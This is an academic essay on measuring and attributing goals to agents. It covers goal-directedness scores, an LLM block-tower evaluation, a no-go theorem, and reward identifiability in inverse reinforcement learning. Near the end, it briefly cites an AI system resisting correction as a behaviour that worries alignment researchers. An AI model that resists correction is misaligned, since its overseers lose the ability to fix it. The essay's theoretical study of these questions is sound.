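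Third, nothing scores above 0 on a utility function it cannot affect. If the mouse can't influence a football match, all its policies have the same expected utility for the number of goals scored. The most random of them is coin tossing, so that is the only model available. It is also the model that the score subtracts, which leaves 0. This is an improvement on Wolpert and Tumer's intelligence score, which gave a lift the maximum score for the same football match.

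The result about scale applies to every utility function of the form *au* + *b* where *a* is not zero. This includes negative values of *a*, which is awkward because they reverse the preference. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69, the same as one that always finds it.

MacDermott and colleagues point this out. They say it fits the idea that the score measures how unlikely a result is to happen by accident, since a mouse moving at random is as unlikely to always miss the cheese as to always get it. They suggest making the score negative whenever the mouse gets less utility than it would by moving at random, which gives the mouse that avoids cheese a score of −0.69. They leave the sign out of the paper for simplicity, but anyone using the score to identify a device's goal needs it.

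### Searching for the goal

The analyst may not have a candidate goal. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of someone who suspects that a content recommender is influencing its users' preferences but does not know in which direction. They extend the measure by taking the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all those that depend on a chosen variable. If the variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to try: one that favours getting it, one that favours missing it, and one that is indifferent.

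An analyst using this search can have trouble telling means from ends. Suppose the mouse's moves affect tomorrow's hunger only through whether it eats the cheese today. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse must then score at least as high for cheese as for hunger. They assign each cheese outcome the average utility of the hunger that follows it, which produces a utility function about cheese that rates every policy exactly as the original did. They consider this useful because an analyst can find evidence of long-term goals without watching for long. But it also means that the analyst can't conclude from the score alone that the mouse eats *in order* not to be hungry.

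Their experiments use a grid of 4 by 10 squares called CliffWorld. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping onto the cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. It receives a reward of 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. The researchers worked out the best policy for goal regions of different lengths, then scored each policy on the actual reward. They also searched for the highest-scoring utility function that a small neural network could represent.

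| Length of goal region | Score on the actual reward | Highest score found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A longer goal region is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The search still finds high scores because the best policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route more precisely. The same effect occurs at a junction with three exits, two of which lead to equally good cheese. A mouse that always takes the left of those two exits scores log 1/2 − log 1/3, or 0.41, for the goal "cheese" and log 3, or 1.10, for the goal "the cheese on the left".

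This matters for the teleological problem because here we know what each policy was optimal for. With the three longer goal regions, the search found a function that scored higher than the actual reward. With the shortest, its best score was below the actual reward's 37.8, which illustrates the paper's warning that a search with a neural network may miss the best function and so gives only a lower bound.

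In the other experiment, the agent followed the best policy but sometimes moved at random. With random choices one time in ten, it scored only 2.4 on the actual reward, but the search found a utility function on which it scored 26.1. The gap is probably because this agent makes mistakes as often beside the cliff as elsewhere, whereas the models make fewer mistakes where mistakes lose more utility. A utility function that makes the cliff less bad would therefore fit the agent better. With random choices nine times in ten, both scores were below 0.1.

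The score also depends heavily on the variables the analyst chooses. If the utility function can refer directly to the mouse's own moves, any mouse that never varies its response gets the maximum score, because we can always write a utility function that rewards exactly those moves. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs. They avoid the problem by using utility functions about the results of moves. One could also penalise complicated utility functions. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and co-authors used a prior that favours simple ones to infer the probability that a system was an agent and not "just a device". They used "device" more narrowly than usual, to mean a system that is not an agent.

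### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard challenge the measure with variations on the example, including one with no cheese. Every policy is then equally good at getting cheese, so they argue that wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it, and that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But this mouse scores 0, by the same result that applied to the football match. They acknowledge this in a footnote and object that 0 is also the highest score possible here, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but it isn't a problem for the measure, which compares a mouse with chance and not with the highest possible score.

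The empty grid raises a different difficulty, because a hungry mouse that searches every corner for cheese also scores 0. Yet it seems to have a goal, like the torpedo that circled in an empty sea. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that a lack of evidence for a goal does not show that the mouse has none. An analyst who wants evidence can put cheese in the grid on some trials.

Another version replaces the mouse with a stone. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the no-influence result may already cover this case, and it does if the analyst knows that the stone can't move. But suppose she wrongly lists three options for it: going to the cheese, going away and staying put. The stone always stays put, so it never gets the cheese. A model that never gets the cheese divides its moves equally between the other two options, so it predicts "stay" with probability 1/2, while chance gives 1/3. The stone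 scores 0.41, and adding the sign makes it mildly averse to cheese. Like the intelligence score, this score depends on which alternatives we think were open to the device.

In the last of these versions, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that the no-influence result might not help, because the mouse's moves may lead to different states that happen to have the same utility. This seems too pessimistic, because although the published proof concerns utilities that the decision doesn't cause, the reasoning needs only that all policies have the same expected utility. The most random policy is still to toss a coin, so the score is still 0. If the mouse would rather fall in from the left, that is a different candidate goal, which we can score separately.

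### This cheese or any cheese?

The problem raised by the tennis player, how specifically to describe a goal, is harder to solve. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, whether it wants to eat the cheese now or only to claim it, and whether its real goal is to stave off hunger.

We can test some of these descriptions against one another. If we put cheddar at one end and mozzarella at the other, and the mouse always goes to the cheddar, it scores 0.69 for cheddar and 0 for cheese in general, because both moves lead to cheese. In the original corridor, with only cheddar, the two descriptions tie at 0.69. So the measure can separate two goals only if the analyst includes a situation in which they call for different moves, and Rajcic and Søgaard are right that one can always invent another distinction. Searching for the highest score doesn't solve this,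 since the search in CliffWorld selected an unduly narrow goal.

Another version of the example puts two mice in the grid. Each can smell the cheese and see the other's decision, and they move simultaneously. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal model contains a loop and the usual calculations fail. Competition between the mice makes the problem harder, because when one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Game theorists have methods for such cases, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

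An analyst who wants to score only one mouse can avoid much of this. She can have each mouse respond to the other's previous move, which removes the loop, and treat the second mouse's policy as part of the first mouse's environment. The second mouse still reacts, so a bluff that wins the cheese three moves later counts in the first mouse's favour. The score applies only to games against that opponent. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the measure may be intractable to compute in large settings even with one agent, so the objection about the amount of computation stands, but the measure can still be well defined.

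### Objective relative to what?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness has no objective measure, because a score like 0.19 describes only the relation between a system and the framework somebody used to model it.

The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow without a further step. A relation between a mouse and a hypothesis can be as much a matter of fact as the distance between a mouse and a wall. Two analysts who agree on the mouse's policy, the candidate goal, the available moves and how often the cheese is on each side should both get 0.19, whatever else they believe about mice, and one who gets 0.3 has made a mistake.

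In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take a position between the two. They argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, a set of commitments about where the system's boundary lies, which variables count as causes, and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal or adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees". To rule that goal out as meaningless, we need a principle that the behaviour doesn't supply, and they give the maximum entropy principle as one example. They regard the choice of frame as arbitrary, and say it is unclear which ways of choosing one are defensible.

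On this view, Rajcic and Søgaard are right about one question and wrong about another. There is an objective answer to how well, compared with chance, the hypothesis that this mouse wants cheese predicts its behaviour in this corridor, but there may be no objective answer to what the mouse wants if all we have is a list of such results. The first kind of answer could be enough for an engineer comparing waiting time with electricity use as the goal of a set of lifts, because she has two stated candidates and one of them may predict the lifts' behaviour much better. If her manager wants the one true goal, her answer depends on which candidates, variables and situations she chooses, and she can't use the scores to make that choice. The situations matter as much as the goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a single different move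 at the start takes them to different parts of a maze.

The disagreement is smaller in practice than it sounds, because Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as useful tools if researchers state their modelling assumptions prominently and apply the measures in suitable settings.

### A weak nose or a weak appetite

A mouse that reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time may care little about cheese, or it may care a great deal but have a poor sense of smell. Suppose it always follows its nose, which points the right way 80 per cent of the time. If the analyst models the mouse as responding to the cheese's true position, it scores 0.19. If she models it as responding to the smell, following the smell is always the best move, and the mouse scores the maximum of 0.69. The measure can therefore distinguish poor information from weak pursuit, but only if the analyst knows what the mouse can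 smell.

With a language model, nobody has a list of its abilities to put into the causal model. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure the abilities separately. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

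A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if that isn't very well, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. A score above 1 means that the researchers underestimated its abilities. If choosing blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, a model's abilities should get it to 18 cm, and its actual towers average 17 cm, then it scores 2/3.

The tasks take place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In the simplest task, the model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. The researchers test how well the model can measure by giving it a separate task in which it only has to estimate one block's height. They then run 10,000 simulations. Each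 one adds errors from the separate task to the true heights, picks the two blocks with the largest estimated heights and records the height of their tower. The average of these tower heights is the result expected if the model fully uses its abilities.

Another task gives the model the heights and asks for two towers as equal in height as possible. A third has the model build those towers while 20 per cent of its actions go wrong at random and extracts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines everything.

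Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but both appeared to fall somewhat short on tasks that required gathering information. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and produced text saying it should probably take multiple measurements, but it took no more and built a poor pair of towers.

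The scores measured how well each model did relative to its abilities, not just whether it succeeded. No model was perfect at building the two towers amid the disruptions, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on that task because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect at building a given arrangement on its own but no better than the others at the whole task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting feature of each model rather than a quirk of one task.

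The larger tasks might have been too long for the models to keep track of. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation at least as long as the original. The models generally did better this way than when they tackled the whole task themselves, so length doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Gemini 2.0 Flash did a little better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

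The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so the shortfall may reflect another goal rather than laziness. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. If a model measures each block once, it could be pursuing tall towers weakly or brevity strongly, and the block tasks don't distinguish the two. The method also estimates ability from behaviour, so if a model makes little effort on the separate measuring task too, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. They assume that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones, which the drop in measurements supports but doesn't prove.

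Rajcic and Søgaard accept that adjusting for ability could in theory deal with the stone and the black hole. If a stone has only one option, its random result and best possible result are the same. The formula then divides 0 by 0 and gives no score, which seems better than a score of 0.41.

A related approach is to make the tasks so easy that ability hardly matters. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use it to measure tendencies such as risk aversion or a bias towards red objects. In one example, a system has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. The researchers estimated the strength of a tendency from the pattern of failures across many such questions, and the estimates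 predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Combining tendencies with abilities predicted success better than either did alone. The study doesn't measure goal-directedness, but its method could be useful for testing a mouse with a suspected bias towards the left.

Neither approach covers a device that is able and willing to reach a goal but is mistaken about where things are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* addresses that case by comparing an agent's moves with a map decoded from its internal activations, so the analyst must again examine the device's internal state.

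## A robot whose every response is known

The analyst saw the mouse in only one corridor, and a behaviourist could attribute any remaining doubt about its goal to that. So suppose we know the complete policy of a small robot. It has one sensor, which reports "light" or "dark" once a second, and it can either roll forward or turn on the spot. It starts by rolling forward, then rolls forward whenever the last reading was "light" and turns whenever it was "dark". There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten readings, and we know what the robot would do after each of them, including those it will never receive.

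Most people would guess that the robot is trying to reach a lamp. If a device's behaviour determines its goal, knowing the robot's every response should let us say whether they are right.

### An environment built around the robot

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, start with a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. She asks whether she can consistently treat it as an agent pursuing a goal. Like Dennett, they regard treating it this way as optional, and they take no view on whether the system is "truly" an agent.

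To attribute a goal to the robot, the theorist invents an environment that takes in the robot's moves and returns sensor readings. At each step, the environment may also produce a success signal, which the robot never sees. The attributed goal is to maximise the probability that this signal occurs at least once. On this interpretation, the invented environment represents what the robot believes about its surroundings and what it is trying to achieve, so it doesn't have to resemble the room the robot is actually in. If no other policy would have a better chance of success in the invented environment, the robot behaves as an ideally rational agent with those beliefs and that goal would.

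This is too easy to satisfy. In an environment where success never occurs, all policies tie for best, so every system is optimal for something, even one that moves at random. McGregor and colleagues therefore ask when a policy is *uniquely* optimal, so that the beliefs and the goal are enough to determine what the robot will do. They conclude that a policy is uniquely optimal for some environment exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that it leaves nothing to chance.

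The proofs are in a companion paper by McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. A robot that tosses a coin to choose its first move shows why a random policy can't be uniquely optimal. Its chance of success is the average of those of two other robots, one that always starts by rolling forward and one that always starts by turning. At least one of these does no worse than the average, so tossing the coin is never the only best policy.

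For a deterministic policy, the proof constructs an environment tailored to that policy. In our robot's case, the environment shows "light" and "dark" at random, whatever the robot does. As long as every move matches the robot's policy, each step succeeds with probability 3/4. After a single move that departs from the policy, no later step succeeds.

Our robot is certain to succeed eventually, since its chance of having missed every time falls to a quarter of its previous value at each step. A rival robot behaves identically except that it turns on its third move if the first two readings are both "light". Those readings come up a quarter of the time, and there is one chance in 64 that none of the first three steps has brought success, so the rival fails with probability 1/256. Our robot's policy is therefore slightly better, and a similar calculation works for any other rival. The chance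 of success at each step need not be 3/4, provided it is neither 0 nor 1. If it were ever certain that the robot had already succeeded, its later moves would make no difference, and its policy would no longer be the only best one.

### What the theorem rules out

This construction works equally well for robots that do not seek light, such as one that turns in the light and rolls forward in the dark, one that taps out the digits of pi, and a broken one that only turns. Each is the perfect agent for an environment in which doing anything other than what it does makes success impossible.

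McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". If having a goal means being the uniquely best policy for some combination of beliefs and success, then every deterministic system has a goal and no other system does. An observer who tests a system's behaviour for signs of a goal would therefore learn only whether the system is deterministic.

The theorem also lets us infer much less than the classical theorems of decision theory do, in which the utilities that represent a preference differ only by a harmless change of scale. Two environments that single out the same policy may have nothing else in common. One might contain a lamp that the robot can reach, and the other only the threat of permanent failure.

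Requiring the robot's attributed beliefs to be consistent over time does not rule out the contrived environment either. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for an environment, then after any exchange of moves and readings, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update is Bayesian, except that the robot has to reason as though it had not yet succeeded. Suppose its first step leads to success and then to room X with probability 0.9, and otherwise to failure and then to room Y. The two rooms give the same readings, but to succeed on its next move the robot must turn in X and roll forward in Y. The best policy is to roll forward, even though the robot is probably in X, because a second success does not count. The contrived environment meets the consistency requirement because, after each correct move, it becomes an environment of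 the same kind, built around the rest of the policy.

McGregor and colleagues don't think all these attributions are equally good. They suspect it will rarely if ever be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying that the agent believes it must do exactly what it does. But they admit that their framework has no way to rank the candidates, and suggest that limits on what an agent can compute or remember may provide one.

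Such limits do change the theorem. Suppose a driver with no memory wants to leave a motorway at the second of endless identical exits. If she turns off with probability *p* at every exit, she succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at 1/4, when *p* is 1/2. Tossing a coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal policy for a driver without memory, though any driver who could count to two would succeed every time. A theorist who uses a limit like this to narrow down the candidates needs evidence for it, and behaviour may not provide that evidence. How much a robot can remember is a fact about its internal state, and a forgetful robot may behave exactly like one with a good memory that it never uses.

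### When the environment is known

The theorist can use the contrived environment only because they are free to invent the robot's beliefs as well as its goal. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually allow themselves less freedom. They assume that the agent behaves optimally in a known environment and try to infer the agent's reward function. In this field, a policy gives a move for each place the agent can be in, and the agent knows the layout.

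Suppose our robot moves between two pads, one under a lamp and one in the shade. Each second it can stay where it is or cross to the other pad. It always crosses to the lamp and stays there. Let *L* and *S* be the rewards for each second on the lamp pad and the shade pad, with a discount factor of 0.9. Staying under the lamp is worth *L* + 0.9*L* + 0.81*L* and so on, which sums to 10*L*. Spending a second in the shade and then returning is worth *S* + 9*L*. The robot's policy is therefore optimal exactly when *L* is at least as large as *S*. This is true of *L* = 1 and *S* = 0, and also of *L* = 5 and *S* = −3.

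Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem, proved a general version of this condition. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it for rewards that depend on the agent's place:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action *a*

*R* lists the reward for each place. P_π contains the probabilities of moving between places under the policy, and P_a contains the corresponding probabilities for action *a*. *I* is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each place to an agent that follows the policy, so the inequality requires the policy to lead, on average, to places at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

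If *R* is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds for every policy. An agent with no preferences has no reason to avoid the lamp, or to do anything else. More observations can't rule out that the agent has no preferences. Amin and Singh point out that an algorithm guaranteed to recognise such an agent would misjudge some agents that do have preferences, because an indifferent agent may by chance behave exactly like one that loves light. They therefore require an algorithm to give the right answer only if the agent has preferences.

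They also set aside harmless differences of scale, which they compare to the choice between dollars and cents. They can remove the remaining ambiguity, which arises because a particular environment never makes the agent choose between certain things.

Suppose we add a third pad with a charger. The robot still goes to the lamp and stays there. We can set the reward for the lamp at 1 and the reward for the shade at 0. If we know only that the charger's reward is between these, we can't work out its value from the robot's ordinary behaviour. But we can build a room in which the robot must choose between staying at the charger for ever and a gamble that puts it under the lamp for ever with probability 1/2, and otherwise in the shade for ever. If it chooses the charger, the charger's reward is at least 1/2. A second room, with a probability of 3/4, would halve the remaining range again, and ten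 such rooms would narrow it to about a thousandth. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely arrange the effects of actions can recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. If she has to pick from a fixed list of environments, choosing the most informative one each time does nearly as well as the best possible plan.

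The experiments reveal no behaviour that we lacked, so they do not by themselves provide a way out of the no-go theorem. If the robot learns about each room through its sensor, its complete policy already contains its responses in all of them. The extra information comes from assuming that the robot understands every room, does what is best for it there, and values the three pads in the same way throughout. Those assumptions exclude the robot that believes it must copy its own policy or fail for ever.

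Even when a robot behaves optimally, what we can infer about its rewards depends on whether they belong to places or to the steps between them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, attach rewards to steps. Suppose the robot's room has a hatch that leads to the lamp half the time and to the charger half the time. A reward of 1 for either outcome gives the hatch the same average value as a reward of 2 for the lamp and 0 for the charger, so we can't tell from the robot's choices which rewards it has. Nor can we learn the reward for rolling through a solid wall, because the robot can never collect it. An experimenter could distinguish the hatch rewards by fixing where the hatch leads, and test the wall reward by knocking a hole in the wall. But changing the room can't reveal potential-based shaping,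 which earlier left the corridor program's best moves unchanged, because it preserves optimal policies in every environment with the same discount. Amin and Singh avoid this problem because they assign rewards to places.

Skalse and colleagues consider an ambiguity harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data would give the same result in the intended application. Somebody who wants a second robot to behave optimally in this room can use any of these reward functions, but the hatch and the wall matter if she wants to know how it would behave after building work. Skalse and colleagues also show that anything computed from ambiguous data inherits the ambiguity, so a cleverer analysis of the same policy will not remove it without further assumptions.

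### A planner, its opposite and a habit

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent behaves optimally or makes only random mistakes. This assumption fits people poorly because they make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an AI system could learn about human preferences without it.

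They split a policy into a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. Our robot might have a rational planner and a reward for being in the light. It might instead have a reward for being in the dark and an anti-rational planner, which always does what is worst by the robot's reward function. Or it might have no reward at all and a planner that is just a fixed habit, producing these moves whatever the reward function is.

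These three behave identically. If *p* is the rational planner and *R* the reward for light, we can define −*p* as the planner that treats every reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

Reversing both the robot's goal and its planning leaves its behaviour unchanged in every room we could build. Amin and Singh's experiments therefore can't distinguish a robot that seeks light competently from one that seeks darkness but always chooses the worst action for its goal. A habit could also produce exactly the same policy. Every possible reward function fits the robot's policy if we combine it with a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that somebody who picks one of these reward functions and acts on it can't rule out a result at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

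The mouse that always ran away from cheese was a simpler case of this problem. MacDermott and colleagues could give it a negative score because they assumed that a device that does worse than chance at something isn't trying to do it. Nothing in the mouse's movements establishes this assumption, though it seems obviously right for a mouse.

When many hypotheses fit, we normally prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that writes out both. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. But the habit with no reward is hardly longer, because its description is just the policy plus "whatever the reward". Another short pair gives the robot a reward of 1 for the move it actually makes and 0 for any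 other, with a planner that picks the move with the largest immediate reward. And if we have a correct description of the planner and the reward, reversing both adds only two minus signs. So we can't use simplicity to decide whether the robot loves light or hates it.

These claims about length are false for some programming languages. One could design a language in which a single character stands for the correct pair and every rival takes a million characters. The argument requires a language in which operations like reversing a sign are short, which seems a reasonable requirement.

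Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that, for a human being, the correct pair of planner and preferences takes longer to describe than the bad pairs. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers can influence how much they will pay for goods. An accurate description would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds, so a particular division of behaviour into preferences and mistakes contains information that the behaviour doesn't.

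It is less plausible for some machines. The shortest description of a strong chess program's policy may well be "search for the moves most likely to win". The correct pair would then be about as short as any other, but not clearly shorter, because a fixed habit can contain the same search, and an anti-rational planner can search for the worst move while treating a win as a loss.

People nevertheless agree fairly often about what others want and when they have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they include a view of what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example would be that agents rarely do the opposite of what they want. We could add that to our description of the robot and conclude that it likes the light, as long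 as we remember that the conclusion depends on the added assumption.

### Agent or device?

Several proposals use probabilities or description lengths to decide whether a system has a goal and, if so, which one. They do better than the no-go theorem might suggest because they compare explanations without requiring agents' behaviour to have any distinctive feature.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting a system's moves: as an agent that mostly chooses the best moves for some goal, or as a "device", in their narrower sense of a system that reacts mechanically to its inputs. They give each explanation a prior probability of 1/2, then use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities from the moves they observe.

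In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four balloons. Each possible goal is to reach one of the balloons, which are red, green, blue and magenta. Each possible device determines the triangle's next move from its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different deterministic rules. The explanations by goal and by device both allow for errors.

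When a triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still looked overwhelmingly like an agent, because so few routes lead there. When a triangle ran in circles, its path was more than 100 million times as probable under the device explanation. Neither explanation worked well for a triangle that moved at random, and the probability that it was a device was 92 per cent.

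The prior matters a great deal in another of their examples, in which the triangle heads for one balloon and then changes course for another. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the device explanation wins easily. If the agent may occasionally switch goals, the agent explanation wins by an even larger factor. Orseau and colleagues have a good reason to allow switches, since people often change their minds, but that reason doesn't come from the triangle's path. The result also depends on the list of goals. A triangle that turns whenever it meets a wall came out as a device. They mention that one might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls, but that goal was not one of the four.

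Orseau and colleagues explain why replacing such lists with every computable explanation, and giving shorter ones more weight, doesn't settle the matter. A device description can contain an interpreter that works out what an agent with a given goal would do, so describing an agent as a device never adds more than the fixed length of the interpreter. Penalising slow computation as well reduces this advantage, but the penalty doesn't count the agent's planning, so everything may look like an agent. They suggest penalising agent descriptions more heavily, for example by counting each bit of the goal's description twice. That seems reasonable as a practical adjustment, but it is hard to see how we could establish from a system's behaviour that two is the right factor.

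McGregor and colleagues regard their theorem as a challenge to this approach. It does challenge any claim that agents and devices are distinct kinds of behaviour. But as a method for comparing explanations, the approach can handle the contrived environment. That environment has to contain the robot's entire policy, so it is no shorter than the policy and offers no advantage over a device description. Orseau and colleagues call their probabilities subjective and say that they depend on the observer's background knowledge.

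Caspar Oesterheld's *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2016) uses Bayesian inference to infer utility functions from physical processes in cellular automata, simple simulated worlds that change by fixed rules. He wanted to define which preferences a preference utilitarian, who thinks we should satisfy preferences, ought to count. The inference requires a prior over utility functions and a way to calculate how probable a process would be under each one. This calculation plays the same role as Armstrong and Mindermann's planner. If it assumed that the process was anti-rational, the same evidence would support the opposite preferences.

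A more direct approach is to compare the number of bits needed to describe a system's behaviour with the number needed to describe its goal. Roughly, Vanessa Kosoy's definition of goal-directed intelligence counts a policy as intelligent in pursuit of a goal if any program that did as well would have to be much longer than the description of the goal. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines a system's *telos* as the length of the description of its behaviour minus the length of the shortest utility function which that behaviour maximises, up to a constant.

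The shortest utility function always returns 0, which is Ng and Russell's zero reward again. To deal with this, the post counts the bits needed to describe the utility function plus the bits needed to pick out the system's behaviour from all the behaviours that are optimal for that function. Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. The zero function might take 5 bits, but every policy maximises it, so identifying the system's policy takes roughly another 1,000 bits and there is no saving. If a 100-bit utility function has so few optimal policies that 50 more bits identify the system's, the total is 150 bits and the saving is 850.

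On this measure, a machine that makes paperclips and overcomes every obstacle has an enormous telos, because its behaviour is very complicated and its goal has a short description. A pocket calculator has almost none, because a description of its "goal" of giving the right answers is as long as a description of what it does. Our robot is more like the calculator, because "roll forward in the light and turn in the dark" is already so short that "reach the lamp" saves very little. Orseau and colleagues say something similar about a thermostat, whose two descriptions are about equally simple. They contrast it with a network trained to play Go, which is easy to describe as wanting to win, but whose mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

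This is probably the best answer to the contrived environment, and it explains why most people would more readily attribute a goal to a Go program than to our robot. But the attribution still depends on more than behaviour. The description lengths depend on the language we use. The comparison also requires an assumption about what the system expects from its environment, for which the post uses a prior that favours environments with short programs. Finally, the post assumes that the system maximises its utility function, which excludes the anti-rational planner before the comparison starts.

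A commenter on the post objected that some behaviour fits no utility function. A system that always moves from state A to B, from B to C and from C back to A seems to prefer each state to the one before it, and no assignment of numbers to the three states can represent that. The post's author replied that a utility function over whole histories could assign higher values to those in which the system keeps cycling. That is correct, but the same freedom let us find a goal for a robot tapping out pi. The commenter answered that such a function is useless if it fits only moves already observed. The complete policy does give us a rule for future moves, but the utility function adds nothing to that rule.

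### If only behaviour can hurt us

Adam Shimi, a researcher in AI alignment, defended behaviourism on different grounds. He argued that people ask whether an AI system is goal-directed because they want to predict whether it will be safe and how well it will perform. Both depend only on what the system does. If two systems always behaved identically but one was more goal-directed, the difference would not affect either prediction. Shimi concluded that goal-directedness should depend only on a system's complete behaviour.

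Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes a pair of systems much like the chess program and its table. One plays noughts and crosses by searching through possible continuations of the game, and the other looks up the same moves in a giant table. By Shimi's argument the two are equally goal-directed, although intuitively only the first seems to be.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that a property can help us predict safety without depending on the same things as safety. Angry people are more dangerous, which is partly why we want to know whether someone is angry. But two people can be equally angry while only one is dangerous, perhaps because the other is tired and goes to bed. Shimi accepted that the original argument probably failed, though he still wanted to assign the same degree of goal-directedness to two systems with the same behaviour.

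Another commenter objected that if a goal is a cause of behaviour, safety can depend entirely on behaviour even though the goal depends on something earlier in the causal chain. Rain makes roads slippery, and whether a car skids may depend only on how slippery the road is, but we would not define rain as slipperiness. This objection seems to me decisive against the inference from safety, although it doesn't show that goals are inner causes.

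Ngo also doubted that it is useful to test a definition on systems that behave identically but think differently. Two general-purpose AI systems could hardly behave alike in every possible situation unless they worked in much the same way or one of them was an impossibly large lookup table. He compared the example to demanding a definition of length for rocket parts that would still work at the speed of light. This is a good reason not to base engineering on thought experiments about lookup tables. But it also means the flaw in the behaviourist's definition matters less, because the cases where it gives an odd answer would almost never arise.

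In a later post, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi called his earlier ideas confused and made a more modest claim. He argued that people who worry about goal-directed systems have in mind a range of possible behaviours, such as resisting correction, and that research should clarify that range. Even someone who defines goals by internal structure needs to know which behaviours the structure is supposed to produce. He denied being a behaviourist in the sense of refusing to ascribe any thinking to a system, and said he favoured Dennett's intentional stance. He also thought examining a system's structure is probably the only practical way to predict what it will do.

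The appeal to Dennett matters because another commenter had cited Armstrong and Mindermann's result against the original argument, writing that without normative assumptions we could assign any goal to a system on the basis of its behaviour. Shimi answered that taking the intentional stance already involves strong normative assumptions, including that the system is roughly rational. The reply is fair, but it changes the claim. Two people with the same complete record of a system's behaviour could still disagree about its goal if they had different standards of rationality, and they could not tell from the record who was right.

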